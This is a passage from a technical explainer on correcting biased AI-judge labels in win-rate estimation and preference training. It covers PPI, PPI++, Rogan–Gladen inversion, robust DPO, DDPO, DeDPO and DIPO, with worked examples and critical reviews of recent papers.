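λ = [Cov(Z, Ẑ) / Var(Ẑ)] × N / (N + n).

In the example, people and the AI both choose A in 42.5% of comparisons, so the covariance is 0.425 − 0.50 × 0.575 = 0.1375. The best weight is (0.1375 / 0.2444) × (10,000 / 10,200) = 0.55. The variance is then

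0.00125 + 0.00038 − 0.00076 = 0.00087,

which gives a standard error of 3.0 points. Human labels alone would need a sample of 0.25 / 0.00087 ≈ 287 to be this precise, so 287 is the effective sample size. In the sample above, the PPI++ estimate is 54 − 0.55 × 2.5 = 52.6%.

When both labels take only two values, the ratio of Cov(Z, Ẑ) to Var(Ẑ) is the rate at which people prefer A when the AI picks A, minus the rate at which they prefer A when the AI picks B. These rates are 74% and 18%, so the ratio is 0.56. PPI++ therefore does almost the same thing as recalibrating each AI label to 0.74 or 0.18 and then applying PPI.

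Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for win rates without ties, no standard estimator based on these labels alone has a lower variance in large samples. If ties count as half a win, the labels take three values, and a single weight may not describe how human labels vary with AI labels.

Chen and colleagues simulated a similar case with AI ratings of 1, 2 or 3. When the average human score did not rise evenly with the AI rating, estimating a separate human average for each rating gave narrower intervals than PPI++. Both methods' intervals still contained the true value about as often as they should.

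### Inverting the error rates

An older method takes the earlier formula for how often the AI labeller picks a response, p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0), and solves it for θ:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With the example's true rates, it gives the correct win rate, (0.575 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.55 = 0.50. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to people's choices. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator, here by a factor of 1.8.

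The developer has to estimate q1 from the roughly 100 pairs where people prefer A and q0 from the roughly 100 where they prefer B. The variance of the result is approximately

(1/J²) × [p(1 − p)/N + ((1 − θ) q0(1 − q0) + θ q1(1 − q1))/n]
= (1/0.3025) × [0.00002 + 0.00084] = 0.0029.

The standard error is 5.4 points, much worse than using the 200 human labels alone.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an identity that explains this. When q0 and q1 come from the doubly labelled sample, the Rogan–Gladen estimate equals the PPI++ formula with λ = 1/J. All the methods are therefore versions of one formula with different weights:

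| Method | λ | Estimate in the sample above | Standard error, points | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 54.0% | 3.5 | 200 |
| PPI++ | 0.55 | 52.6% | 3.0 | 287 |
| PPI | 1 | 51.5% | 3.3 | 223 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.82 | 49.4% | 5.4 | 87 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate happens to be close to the true 50% in this sample, but it varies the most over many samples. The same pattern holds for any imperfect labeller that does better than chance. The best λ is never above 1, because it is a difference between two probabilities multiplied by a fraction. Rogan–Gladen's weight, 1/J, is always above 1, so PPI's weight of 1 is closer to the best λ and gives a lower variance.

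### The limit on the gain

Let ρ be the correlation between human and AI labels. Substituting the best λ into the variance formula gives

variance = [Var(Z)/n] × [1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)].

The effective sample size is therefore

n / [1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)].

As N grows, this approaches n / (1 − ρ²), so AI labels can multiply the value of the human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), however many the developer adds. More AI labels can make p almost exact, but they provide no information about the part of people's choices that AI labels do not predict.

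In the example, ρ² is 0.31. Combining the 200 human labels with 1,000 AI labels gives an estimate as precise as one from about 270 human labels alone. That equivalent number rises to about 287 with 10,000 AI labels and 290 with an unlimited number.

If people are evenly split and the AI's errors are symmetric, an agreement rate of a gives ρ = 2a − 1. The limit is then 1 / [4a(1 − a)]:

| Agreement rate | ρ | Greatest possible gain | Most that 200 human labels can be worth |
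|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.40 | 1.2 times | 238 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 1.6 times | 313 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 2.8 times | 556 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 5.3 times | 1,053 |

The gain rises steeply only at agreement rates that are uncommon for human preferences. In the CaLLM study's Chatbot Arena test, agreement was 63% before recalibration and 68% after. With balanced errors, those rates would allow gains of only 7% and 15%.

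Disagreement among people also limits the gain. If people split 80 to 20 on every comparison, an AI labeller can agree with human labels at most 80% of the time. If A is also the favourite in half of the comparisons and B in the other half, no AI labeller can make one human label worth more than 1.6 human labels used alone.

In a test on a search task, the gain from adding AI labels levelled off quickly. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated the share of relevant products among the top four search results. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding 60,000 queries labelled by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.50, about as much as having 1.6 times as many human labels would. With only 3,000 AI-labelled queries, the result was almost the same, and the formula above implies that 300 would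 have reduced the standard error to about 3.6.

Divekar also applied the method to three versions of a working search system, using 100 human labels and 8,400 AI judgements. The AI judgements alone were too high for all three versions and could not show which was better. The corrected estimates ranked the versions in the same order as a later experiment with customers. This is encouraging, but a random ranking of three versions would match that order one time in six.

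### How the methods compare in practice

Chen and colleagues tested the estimators in simulations with 2,000 comparisons, of which 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. They varied the true win rate from 10% to 90% and set the AI's sensitivity and specificity between 60% and 80%. All the corrected methods had close to the intended coverage, although the Rogan–Gladen intervals were often wider than necessary.

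In simulations where sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI intervals, compared with only 12% in the worked example. The difference was larger in the simulations because many simulated labellers were weaker and many true win rates were far from 50%, where human labels alone are already fairly precise. At 60% sensitivity and specificity, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

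The researchers also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the responses of two models. They compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, using 414 to 494 votes for each pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as AI labellers. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers kept a random 10% of the human votes, hid the rest, and calculated a 90% interval for the win rate.

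| Method | How often the interval contained the true win rate | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels alone | From 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the labeller and models | Not reported |
| PPI | Slightly over 90% | 35–44 points |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 27–30 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76–96 points |

In three of the six combinations of labeller and models, intervals based on the AI labels alone never contained the true win rate. One of the three used GPT-5.2, so a newer labeller did not remove the need for a correction.

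The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, using the 41 to 49 human votes alone. For samples of this size, the usual formula gives 90% intervals about 24–26 points wide. The test shows that PPI++ is a much better correction than Rogan–Gladen, but the published PPI++ intervals are wider than these, so it does not show any benefit from adding AI labels.

Little benefit was possible in any case. The best labelling in the study was GPT-5.2's on Claude against Gemini 2.5 Pro, where its estimated specificity of 0.64 and sensitivity of 0.82 limit the gain to about 28%. On Claude against Qwen, both labellers had a J of only 0.14, which limits the gain to about 2%. These estimates are uncertain because each comes from fewer than 50 human labels.

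### Using probabilities instead of choices

Keeping the AI labeller's probabilities can raise the limit. Suppose the labeller agrees with people 80% of the time overall, but it is right 95% of the time on half the comparisons and 65% of the time on the other half. If people are evenly split, its choices alone give a greatest possible gain of 1.6. If its probabilities correctly distinguish the two halves, the average variance that remains in the human labels is

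(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 2 = 0.1375.

Dividing the original variance of 0.25 by this figure gives a gain of 1.8.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, measured the effect on three collections of text: news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B each gave a probability for every category. Wang and Li used the same human labels to correct both the original probabilities and a version rounded to the most likely category. They estimated regression coefficients, such as the difference in hate speech between two websites, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to win rates.

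Using the AI's probabilities instead of rounded labels reduced the error in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3.4–20.8%, when the PPI correction gave the AI output full weight. The reduction was only 0.6–4.1% when the researchers first used the human labels to fit a model that predicted people's choices from the AI output, because fitting this model already makes better use of rounded labels.

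Giving the AI labels too much weight can also make the estimate less accurate than using human labels alone. On the protest reports, the error was 5.19 points with human labels alone, 5.21–5.40 with PPI using rounded labels, and 4.38–4.53 with PPI using probabilities. On the online comments, PPI with rounded labels was again worse than human labels alone for all three models, and PPI with probabilities was better than human labels alone only for Claude Sonnet 5.

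The uncorrected AI labels had an even lower error on the protest reports, at 3.4–4.1 points. Their bias there was smaller than the random error from correcting them with 450 human labels. A developer cannot know this without human labels to measure the bias.

### Restricting the possible error rates

Maximum likelihood is another way to combine the labels. It finds the values of θ, q1 and q0 that make the observed labels most probable. Each doubly labelled comparison has one of four outcomes, with probabilities θq1, θ(1 − q1), (1 − θ)(1 − q0) and (1 − θ)q0. When a comparison has only an AI label, that label favours A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. In large samples, this method has the same variance as PPI++.

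Knowing the error rates in advance would help much more. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, show that if q0 and q1 are known exactly, the variance falls to

[θ(1 − θ)/n] × 1 / [1 + (N/n)ρ²].

If the AI's error rates were already known, the standard error in the worked example would be 0.9 points instead of 3.0. Almost all the uncertainty in the PPI++ estimate therefore comes from estimating the AI's errors from 200 pairs. But a developer who assumed a sensitivity of 0.90 when it was really 0.85 would underestimate the win rate by about 4 points, and more AI labels would not reduce that error.

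Shen and colleagues' method, constrained maximum likelihood, uses a milder restriction. It calculates a plausible range for both sensitivity and specificity from the human-labelled sample, then searches only within those ranges. They used 75% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 75% probability given the data and a neutral starting assumption. In the example, with 100 pairs for each rate, the ranges would be about 80–88% for sensitivity and 64–75% for specificity.

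The researchers tested the method on the error rate of a toxicity classifier and on the share of unsafe responses from a language model. The method reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by up to about 9% compared with PPI++. A version that grouped items by the AI's confidence and estimated separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30%, mostly when human labels were scarce. If mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of human labels, the largest reductions are equivalent to having about 1.1 and 1.4 times as many labels.

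These gains are useful, but the evidence for them has gaps. The tasks were about safety, where the AI's errors may be more regular than its errors about preferences. The method also uses the same human labels to set the ranges and to fit the estimate. The paper's theory does not cover this, because its results apply to fixed error rates, not ranges estimated from the data.

### Very small human samples

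PPI can fail badly with a handful of human labels because a small sample may contain none of the AI's errors. If the AI agrees with people 90% of the time, there is a 21% chance that 15 comparisons labelled by both will show no disagreement. The estimated bias and its estimated variance are then both zero. With 10,000 AI labels, PPI would give a standard error of only 0.5 points, even though it had not corrected the AI's win rate.

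The weight λ is also hard to estimate. With 15 pairs from the worked example, the estimate of λ would have a standard error of about 0.2, so values from 0.1 to 1 would be common. Choosing λ from the same few labels makes the variance look smaller than it is.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a Python package that applies PPI to small evaluations. The package reports no corrected statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo based this minimum partly on simulations and partly on earlier work by Eyre and Madras, who found that with very few human labels, PPI was sometimes worse than using those labels alone. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system compared. When the sample is small, the package also moves λ towards a more stable value, and it includes the uncertainty about λ in its intervals.

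The package does not yet protect against a sample with perfect agreement. Arawjo suggests adding two invented pairs to the human-labelled sample, one with an error in each direction. With 15 real pairs, this leaves the estimated bias at zero but raises its standard error to √(0.118 / 17) = 0.083, or 8.3 points, a much more realistic figure than 0.5.

To test the package, Arawjo simulated evaluations in which two or more systems were equally good and counted how often a statistical test found a difference. A test with a 5% significance level should do this 5% of the time. Arawjo ran nine corrected tests, each on 2,046 scenarios with different biases, sample sizes and types of score. Their false positive rates stayed close to 5%, while the same tests on uncorrected AI scores often had far higher rates. These simulations compared average scores, not direct win rates, but the correction works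 the same way for both.

Uncorrected tests often gave false positives even when agreement was high. For scores of 0 or 1, tests using an AI judge with a κ of 0.81, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect agreement, gave false positives about 37% of the time. Errors distort the win rate most when they all favour one system, as labeller B's errors all favoured longer responses. If two models are equally good and agreement is 95%, such errors would give the favoured model a win rate of 55%, which is ten standard errors above 50% with 10,000 labels.

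Arawjo advises using AI labels only when ρ² is at least 0.2, and preferably at least 0.4. With balanced errors, these thresholds correspond to agreement rates of about 72% and 82%. In the simulations, adding an AI judge with a ρ² of 0.4 made a human sample as informative as one about 1.6 times as large, on average. Whether a smaller gain is worthwhile depends on what the AI labels cost.

### When inverting the error rates is preferable

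PPI and PPI++ need human labels from the comparison whose win rate the developer wants to estimate. Rogan–Gladen can use human labels from a different comparison, as long as the AI has the same sensitivity and specificity in both.

Suppose the 200 doubly labelled pairs come from the earlier comparison, where people preferred each model half the time. The developer then collects 10,000 AI labels, but no human ones, for a new comparison in which people prefer the first model 70% of the time. If the error rates have not changed, the AI picks the first model in

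0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 68.5%

of the new comparisons. PPI subtracts the old bias of 7.5 points and gives 61%. PPI++ does even worse, at 56%, because it relies more on the old human average. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.685 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.55 = 70%, the correct answer.

This estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points. About 76 new human labels would give the same precision without any assumption about the AI's errors. Reusing the old labels therefore makes sense mainly when new ones are unavailable or there are many models to compare.

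The assumption of equal error rates can easily fail. If the AI's specificity in the new comparison were 0.65 instead of 0.70, Rogan–Gladen would overestimate the win rate by 2.7 points. In general, the error is

[θ × (change in q1) − (1 − θ) × (change in q0)] / J,

where J comes from the old sample. A weak labeller has a low J, which magnifies even a small change.

Fiedler tested this kind of reuse on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged whether the reasoning of two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, led to the right answer. Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on Qwen and applied them to Gemma 3 as well. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the Rogan–Gladen method estimated that it was 33 points less accurate (95% interval 19 to 49).

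The judge, Mistral Large, recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Measuring its error rates separately for each model removed the confident but wrong conclusion, but left a wide interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead.

Even so, three of the four PPI++ intervals on biology lay entirely above the true difference. Fiedler treats this as a sign that PPI++ is unreliable when the judge is poor. An unlucky sample may also explain it, because all four intervals used the same random split of the questions into those with human labels and those without. Telling these explanations apart would require repeating the split many times.

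Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them before sharing error rates. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one is not enough to justify sharing. Take the labeller from the previous section that made all its errors in favour of the longer response. If model A always writes the longer response, the labeller's sensitivity is 1.0 and its specificity is 0.6. If A always writes the shorter one, these rates swap, and J is 0.6 in both cases. A developer who measured the rates in the first case and applied them to an evenly matched comparison in the second would get

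(0.30 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.60 = −0.17,

an impossible win rate of −17%. The developer therefore has to check sensitivity and specificity separately, which takes some human labels from the new comparison.

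## Correcting the training objective

Like a win rate, a training loss is an average over comparisons, so the corrections from the previous section also apply to training. A developer can invert known error rates, as in Rogan–Gladen, or subtract an error measured on a human-labeled sample, as in PPI.

One change of notation makes the methods easier to compare. Let m now be the model's margin in favour of the first response, whichever response the label prefers. The DPO loss is −log σ(m) when the label z is 1 and −log σ(−m) when it is 0. A single formula covers both cases:

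ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^m) − z × m.

The label appears only in the last term, so the average loss over several labels equals the loss for their average. If 54% of people prefer the first response, training on their separate labels is the same as training on a target of 0.54, and the loss is lowest when σ(m) = 0.54. The formula also works for targets below 0 or above 1, which the corrections described later produce. It also applies to a reward model, where m is the difference between the two responses' scores.

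### Inverting a known flip rate

The simplest case is an AI labeller that flips every human label with the same known probability ε. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for this with the loss

[(1 − ε) ℓ(z) − ε ℓ(1 − z)] / (1 − 2ε).

The loss rewards the model for fitting the recorded label and penalizes it, by a smaller amount, for fitting the opposite one. This is equivalent to replacing the recorded label z with the target (z − ε) / (1 − 2ε), where ε is the probability that a label is wrong. The target is the Rogan–Gladen formula with sensitivity and specificity both equal to 1 − ε.

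At ε = 0.4, the weights on the two losses are 3 and −2, so a recorded 1 becomes a target of 3 and a recorded 0 becomes a target of −2. If the true label is 1, the average target is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−2) = 1, which matches the true label. For a model with a margin of 1, the loss is −1.69 when the recorded label is right and 3.31 when it is wrong. With the same 0.6 and 0.4 weights, these average 0.31, which is the loss for the true label, but each individual loss is far from that average.

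Chowdhury and colleagues show that, because of this scatter, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels.

| Flip rate ε | Weight on the recorded label | Weight on the opposite label | Flipped labels needed per clean label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 3 | −2 | 25 |

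The factor comes from comparing two upper bounds, so it is approximate. In the earlier example with a flip rate of 0.2, people split 80 to 20 and the exact figure was 3.8.

Ordinary DPO gives each comparison a weight that falls towards 0 as the model agrees more with the label. Robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to that weight, so training keeps pushing the model towards the recorded label even after the model agrees with it. At ε = 0.4, the added term is 2. On average, the pushes from right and wrong labels cancel enough to leave the push that a clean label would give.

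Label smoothing is an older alternative that adds the two losses instead of subtracting one. It replaces a recorded label of 1 with 0.6 and a recorded label of 0 with 0.4. When the true label is 1, the average target is 0.52 with smoothing, 0.6 with uncorrected labels, and 1 with robust DPO. Smoothing discourages overconfidence but moves the average target further from the true label.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested these methods by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They flipped 40% of 10,000 labels at random and scored the generated reviews with the sentiment classifier that had supplied the original labels. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for label smoothing. Ordinary DPO trained on the labels before flipping also scored 0.99. The factor of 25 makes the 10,000 noisy labels equivalent to about 400 clean ones,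 which may be enough for a task this simple.

A second test used Anthropic's dialogue data, where the flip rate was unknown, so the researchers tried four values and chose 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. With Llama 2 7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for label smoothing. The paper gives no margins of error.

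The main weakness is the assumption of random errors. Take labeller B from earlier, which picks the longer response in 70% of comparisons when people prefer it in 50%. With B's disagreement rate of 20% as ε, robust DPO gives an average target of

(0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.83,

so the correction increases the length bias from 20 points to 33. Using B's separate error rates for longer and shorter responses would give the correct 50%, but only a developer who already suspected length would measure them.

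### Subtracting the measured error

A random sample of human labels removes the need to know the pattern of errors in advance. The simplest way to use it is naive mixing, which leaves most of the bias in place. In the example from the previous section, people prefer model A in 54% of 200 comparisons, while the AI labeller prefers it in 60% of the same comparisons and in 57.5% of another 10,000. If the model treats all these comparisons alike, training on the pooled labels gives a probability of

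(200 × 0.54 + 10,000 × 0.575) / 10,200 = 57.4%.

The human labels change the result by 0.1 points. With N AI labels and n human labels, a fraction N/(n + N) of the bias remains, which is 98% here. Collecting more labels of both kinds in the same ratio does not reduce the remaining bias.

*Doubly Robust Self-Training* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) shows that naive mixing differs from a proper correction only in one divisor. Naive mixing is equivalent to averaging the loss over all comparisons using their AI labels, then adding the sum of ℓ(Z) − ℓ(Ẑ) over the human-labelled comparisons, divided by n + N. Dividing that sum by n instead removes the bias. In the example, the correction under naive mixing is 51 times too small.

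Two methods from February 2026 apply this idea to DPO. The first is Debiased DPO (DDPO), introduced by Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. Its loss is

(mean of ℓ(Ẑ) over the N AI labels) + (mean of ℓ(Z) − ℓ(Ẑ) over the n doubly labelled pairs).

The full version also reweights the second mean when different models wrote the two sets of responses, but here those weights are 1. If the model assigns the same probability to every comparison, minimising this loss sets that probability to 57.5 − (60 − 54) = 51.5%, which is the PPI estimate.

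The formula for ℓ shows what each human label contributes. The term log(1 + e^m) cancels, leaving

ℓ(Z) − ℓ(Ẑ) = (Ẑ − Z) × m.

This term is zero when the two labels agree. When they disagree, it is −m if people chose the first response and +m if they chose the second. If m is instead the margin for the response that people chose, every disagreement adds −m. Because −m is linear in the margin, it pushes the model towards the human choice with the same strength however large the margin becomes.

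Suppose a developer has 500 doubly labelled pairs and 50,000 AI labels, and the human and AI labels agree on 80% of the pairs. The 400 pairs where they agree affect the correction only by counting towards n, the number of pairs it is divided by. All the nonzero terms come from the other 100 pairs. At the start of training, one disagreement has as much influence as 200 AI labels.

### The target behind each human label

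The second method, DeDPO, is from Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, who developed it for image generators. It uses the same correction but averages the AI loss over all n + N comparisons, including those with human labels. Its formula also accepts a probability g from the AI labeller in place of Ẑ. The loss is then equivalent to ordinary training with one target per comparison. The target is g where there is no human label, and

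g + [(n + N)/n] × (Z − g)

where there is one. In the main experiments, Pham and colleagues used 1,250 human labels and 3,750 AI labels, so the factor is 5,000/1,250 = 4.

| Human label | AI probability | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 0.9 | −2.7 |

These targets look strange individually, but their average is correct. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 0.2 to a kind of comparison on which people are evenly split. In the quarter with human labels, the average target is (3.4 − 0.6)/2 = 1.4. In the other three quarters, it is 0.2. The overall average is 0.25 × 1.4 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.50, which is the human rate.

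The correction therefore depends on the model treating the two groups alike. The targets in the human-labelled quarter have to overshoot because they also compensate for errors in comparisons that no person has labelled. The overshoot grows as the number of human labels falls. With 1,250 human labels and about 98,000 AI labels, the difference between the human label and the AI probability is multiplied by about 80, so a human label of 1 and an AI probability of 0.2 give a target of about 64.

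### A loss with no lower bound

Targets outside the range from 0 to 1 create a problem for flexible models. The argument below is not from either paper but follows from the formula for ℓ. For a target w, the loss is log(1 + e^m) − w × m. When m is large, log(1 + e^m) is almost equal to m, so the loss is about (1 − w) × m, which falls without limit as m grows if w is above 1. If w is below 0, the loss falls without limit as m becomes more negative.

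With a target of 3.4, the loss is 0.69 at a margin of m = 0, −12 at m = 5 and −24 at m = 10, whereas the loss for an ordinary label never falls below 0. A model that can set each comparison's margin separately could therefore reduce the total loss without limit by raising the margin on a single disagreement.

Such a model would also defeat the purpose of the correction, because it could memorise the disagreements and push their margins to extremes while following the AI labels everywhere else. The unbiasedness proofs do not rule this out, because they concern the average loss of a fixed model, whereas training chooses the model based on the sample.

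This problem can also arise in a small group of comparisons, even if the model doesn't memorise single ones. Suppose people choose the first response in all ten doubly labelled pairs on a rare topic, and the AI chooses it in seven. The correction then adds 30 percentage points to the AI's rate on the topic's other comparisons. If that rate is 80%, the corrected rate is 110%, and no finite margin minimises the loss for that group.

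Restricting the targets to between 0 and 1 would restore a lower bound but undo the correction. The targets of 3.4 and −0.6 would become 1 and 0, the original human labels, and the method would revert to naive mixing. Robust DPO has the same problem with its targets of 3 and −2.

The theory in all three papers assumes bounds that rule out the problem. Chowdhury and colleagues bound the model's parameters and outputs, Xia and colleagues bound the rewards, and Pham and colleagues assume that every margin lies between −M and M for some constant M. In the experiments, short training and low learning rates probably prevented the problem. Pham and colleagues trained the larger of their two image models for only 100 steps, with a learning rate of 0.00000002. Xia and colleagues trained for two or three epochs with default settings.

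In early experiments on image recognition, Zhu and colleagues found that minimising the corrected loss directly could make training unstable, so they multiplied the correction by a number α that rose from near 0 to 1 over the training run. With the factor of 4 above, the target for a human label of 1 and an AI probability of 0.2 is 0.2 + α × 3.2. At α = 0.25 the target equals the human label, as in naive mixing, so training moves from AI labels alone through naive mixing to the full correction. Because the targets become large only late in training, they have little time to produce extreme margins.

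Even with that schedule, the correction sometimes did worse than naive mixing. With 20% of the labels, its accuracy was 5.5 points higher on a set of 100 image classes but 0.4 points lower on a smaller version of the dataset. Naive mixing was also better at detecting objects in driving scenes once a quarter of the labels were available.

### What the guarantees require

Xia and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much reward DDPO loses compared with the best possible model. Leaving out constants and the term for estimated weights, the bound is

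√(v/N) + √(v × ν/n),

where v measures the flexibility of the model and ν is the rate at which human and AI labels disagree. The second term suggests a large saving. At ν = 0.2, it is as small as the corresponding bound for five times as many human labels used alone.

The actual gain can be much smaller, because the ratio of two upper bounds can differ from the ratio of the actual errors. When people are evenly split, a human label used to estimate a win rate has variance 0.25, and Ẑ − Z has variance 0.20 at 80% agreement. With the correction at full weight, one human label is therefore equivalent to at most 1.25 human labels used alone, rather than the 5 obtained by comparing the bounds.

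The rate ν at which AI and human labels disagree cannot approach zero under the assumptions of Xia and colleagues' theorem. The theorem uses the Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards, in which the less popular response has some chance of winning every comparison, so even the best possible AI labeller will disagree with some human labels. Xia and colleagues describe ν as small when the labeller is well aligned with people. The theorem remains valid for a fixed ν, but it then guarantees only a constant-factor improvement over human labels alone.

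The guarantee for DeDPO needs a similar qualification, because it is informative mainly when human and AI labels increase together. Pham and colleagues bound the squared error of the trained model's margins by one term proportional to 1/(n + N) and another that depends on the fourth power of the AI labeller's error. With n fixed, AI labels cannot replace human ones without limit, because for a single win rate DeDPO reduces to PPI, where the gain from extra AI labels is limited. The constant in front of the first term must therefore grow with the factor (n + N)/n.

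DeDPO's guarantee also requires an AI labeller that has not learned from the human labels used for the correction. Measuring bias after recalibration requires separate labels for the same reason. Pham and colleagues note that splitting the human labels in half would satisfy DeDPO's requirement but weaken both the labeller and the trained model when labels are scarce. They recommend a pretrained labeller instead.

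### How well DDPO worked

Xia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to write summaries and answer single questions. For the main tests, they simulated an AI labeller by flipping 40% of the labels in human preference datasets at random, then restored the human labels on 20% of the comparisons. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's response to a reference response. The last column uses the original labels throughout.

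| Task | Source of AI labels | Before preference training | Naive mixing | DDPO | All original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Random flips | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | Random flips | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

With random flips, DDPO closed about 90% of the gap between naive mixing and the full set of original labels. In the last row, where a weak model supplied the AI labels, it closed about 60%. The agreement rates were similar (60% and 62%), so the pattern of errors may explain the difference, but the judge model also changed.

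The "human" labels in the last row came from a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which also judged the final responses. In a separate test on film reviews, GPT-4o-mini supplied the "human" labels. The tests with real human labels used artificial errors instead of real AI errors, so none of the experiments combined labels from people with labels from an AI model.

Random flips are also an odd test of a method designed for systematic bias. Robust DPO corrects for random flips, but Xia and colleagues did not include it in the comparison. It could not have gained much from the flipped labels, because there were 80 of them for every 20 human labels, and by the factor of 25 those 80 were worth about three clean labels.

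The most important missing comparison is with DPO trained on the 20% of human labels alone. The theory for win rates gives a reason to expect that this would do well. Take 200 doubly labelled pairs and 800 AI labels, with people evenly split and 40% random flips. The variance of the corrected estimate is

0.25/800 + 0.40/200 = 0.0023,

compared with 0.25/200 = 0.00125 for the human labels alone. The correction would reduce the value of 200 human labels to that of 108. Even the best weight λ would raise it only to about 207, because labels with 60% agreement carry so little information.

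Given this calculation, DDPO's advantage over naive mixing is weak evidence that the AI labels helped. Naive mixing left about a third of the labels wrong, so DDPO could have improved on it simply by relying mostly on the human labels. If the summary experiment used the whole public dataset of about 92,000 comparisons, people labeled 20% of them, or more than 18,000, which may be enough to train a good model without any AI labels. The calculation does not prove that human labels alone would have beaten DDPO, because training a model is more complicated than estimating a win rate.

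DDPO sometimes did better than training on all the original labels. When the models sampled summaries more randomly, at a temperature of 1.0, DDPO won 63.9% of comparisons and the model trained on all the original labels won 62.1%. DDPO had less information, so the difference is either random variation, which the results do not quantify, or an effect of DDPO's constant push on the margins. A stronger push could also explain part of its advantage over naive mixing. Tuning β and the learning rate separately for each method would help settle this.

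### DIPO: correcting a win rate during training

Xia and colleagues' second method, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), builds on identity preference optimization (IPO) and does not rely on the Bradley–Terry model. IPO maximises the probability that people prefer the trained model's response to the starting model's, minus a KL penalty. This probability is a win rate, so DIPO estimates it much as PPI would. At each step, the model in training writes new responses and the AI labeller compares them with the starting model's. The algorithm then corrects the resulting win rate by subtracting the average of Ẑ − Z on the human-labelled pairs.

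The human-labelled pairs contain old responses, so the algorithm weights each pair by how likely the current models are to write it. These weights can become extreme. If training makes each of 100 tokens in a response 5% more likely, the response's weight rises by a factor of 131. The algorithm therefore keeps the weights within fixed limits.

Xia and colleagues prove that DIPO estimates the win rate with the lowest possible variance in large samples. The proof requires the AI labeller's probabilities to approach people's, so it does not cover a labeller with a persistent bias.

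In the experiments, models supplied all the labels. On summaries, DIPO won 71.7% of comparisons, compared with 66.2% for IPO with naive mixing and 85.3% for IPO with all the original labels. But a simpler version of IPO that trains on a fixed dataset, without the debiasing step, won 73.1%. DIPO+, which adds a second estimate of the win rate based only on human labels, won 77.6%. As its formula is written, adding the second estimate also halves the relative strength of the KL penalty, which may explain part of the improvement.

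### How well DeDPO worked

The DeDPO experiments include the human-only baseline that the DDPO experiments lack. Pham and colleagues trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the larger SDXL. These models create an image by removing noise step by step, so the margin m measures how much more training has improved noise removal for one image than for the other. The AI labeller was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which agreed with people on about 80% of held-out pairs. The table gives the average PickScore, the output of a model trained to predict which images people prefer.

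| Dataset and model | 1,250 human labels | With 3,750 AI labels, naive mixing | With 3,750 AI labels, DeDPO | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiFA-5K, SD1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| FiFA-5K, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| HPDv2, SD1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

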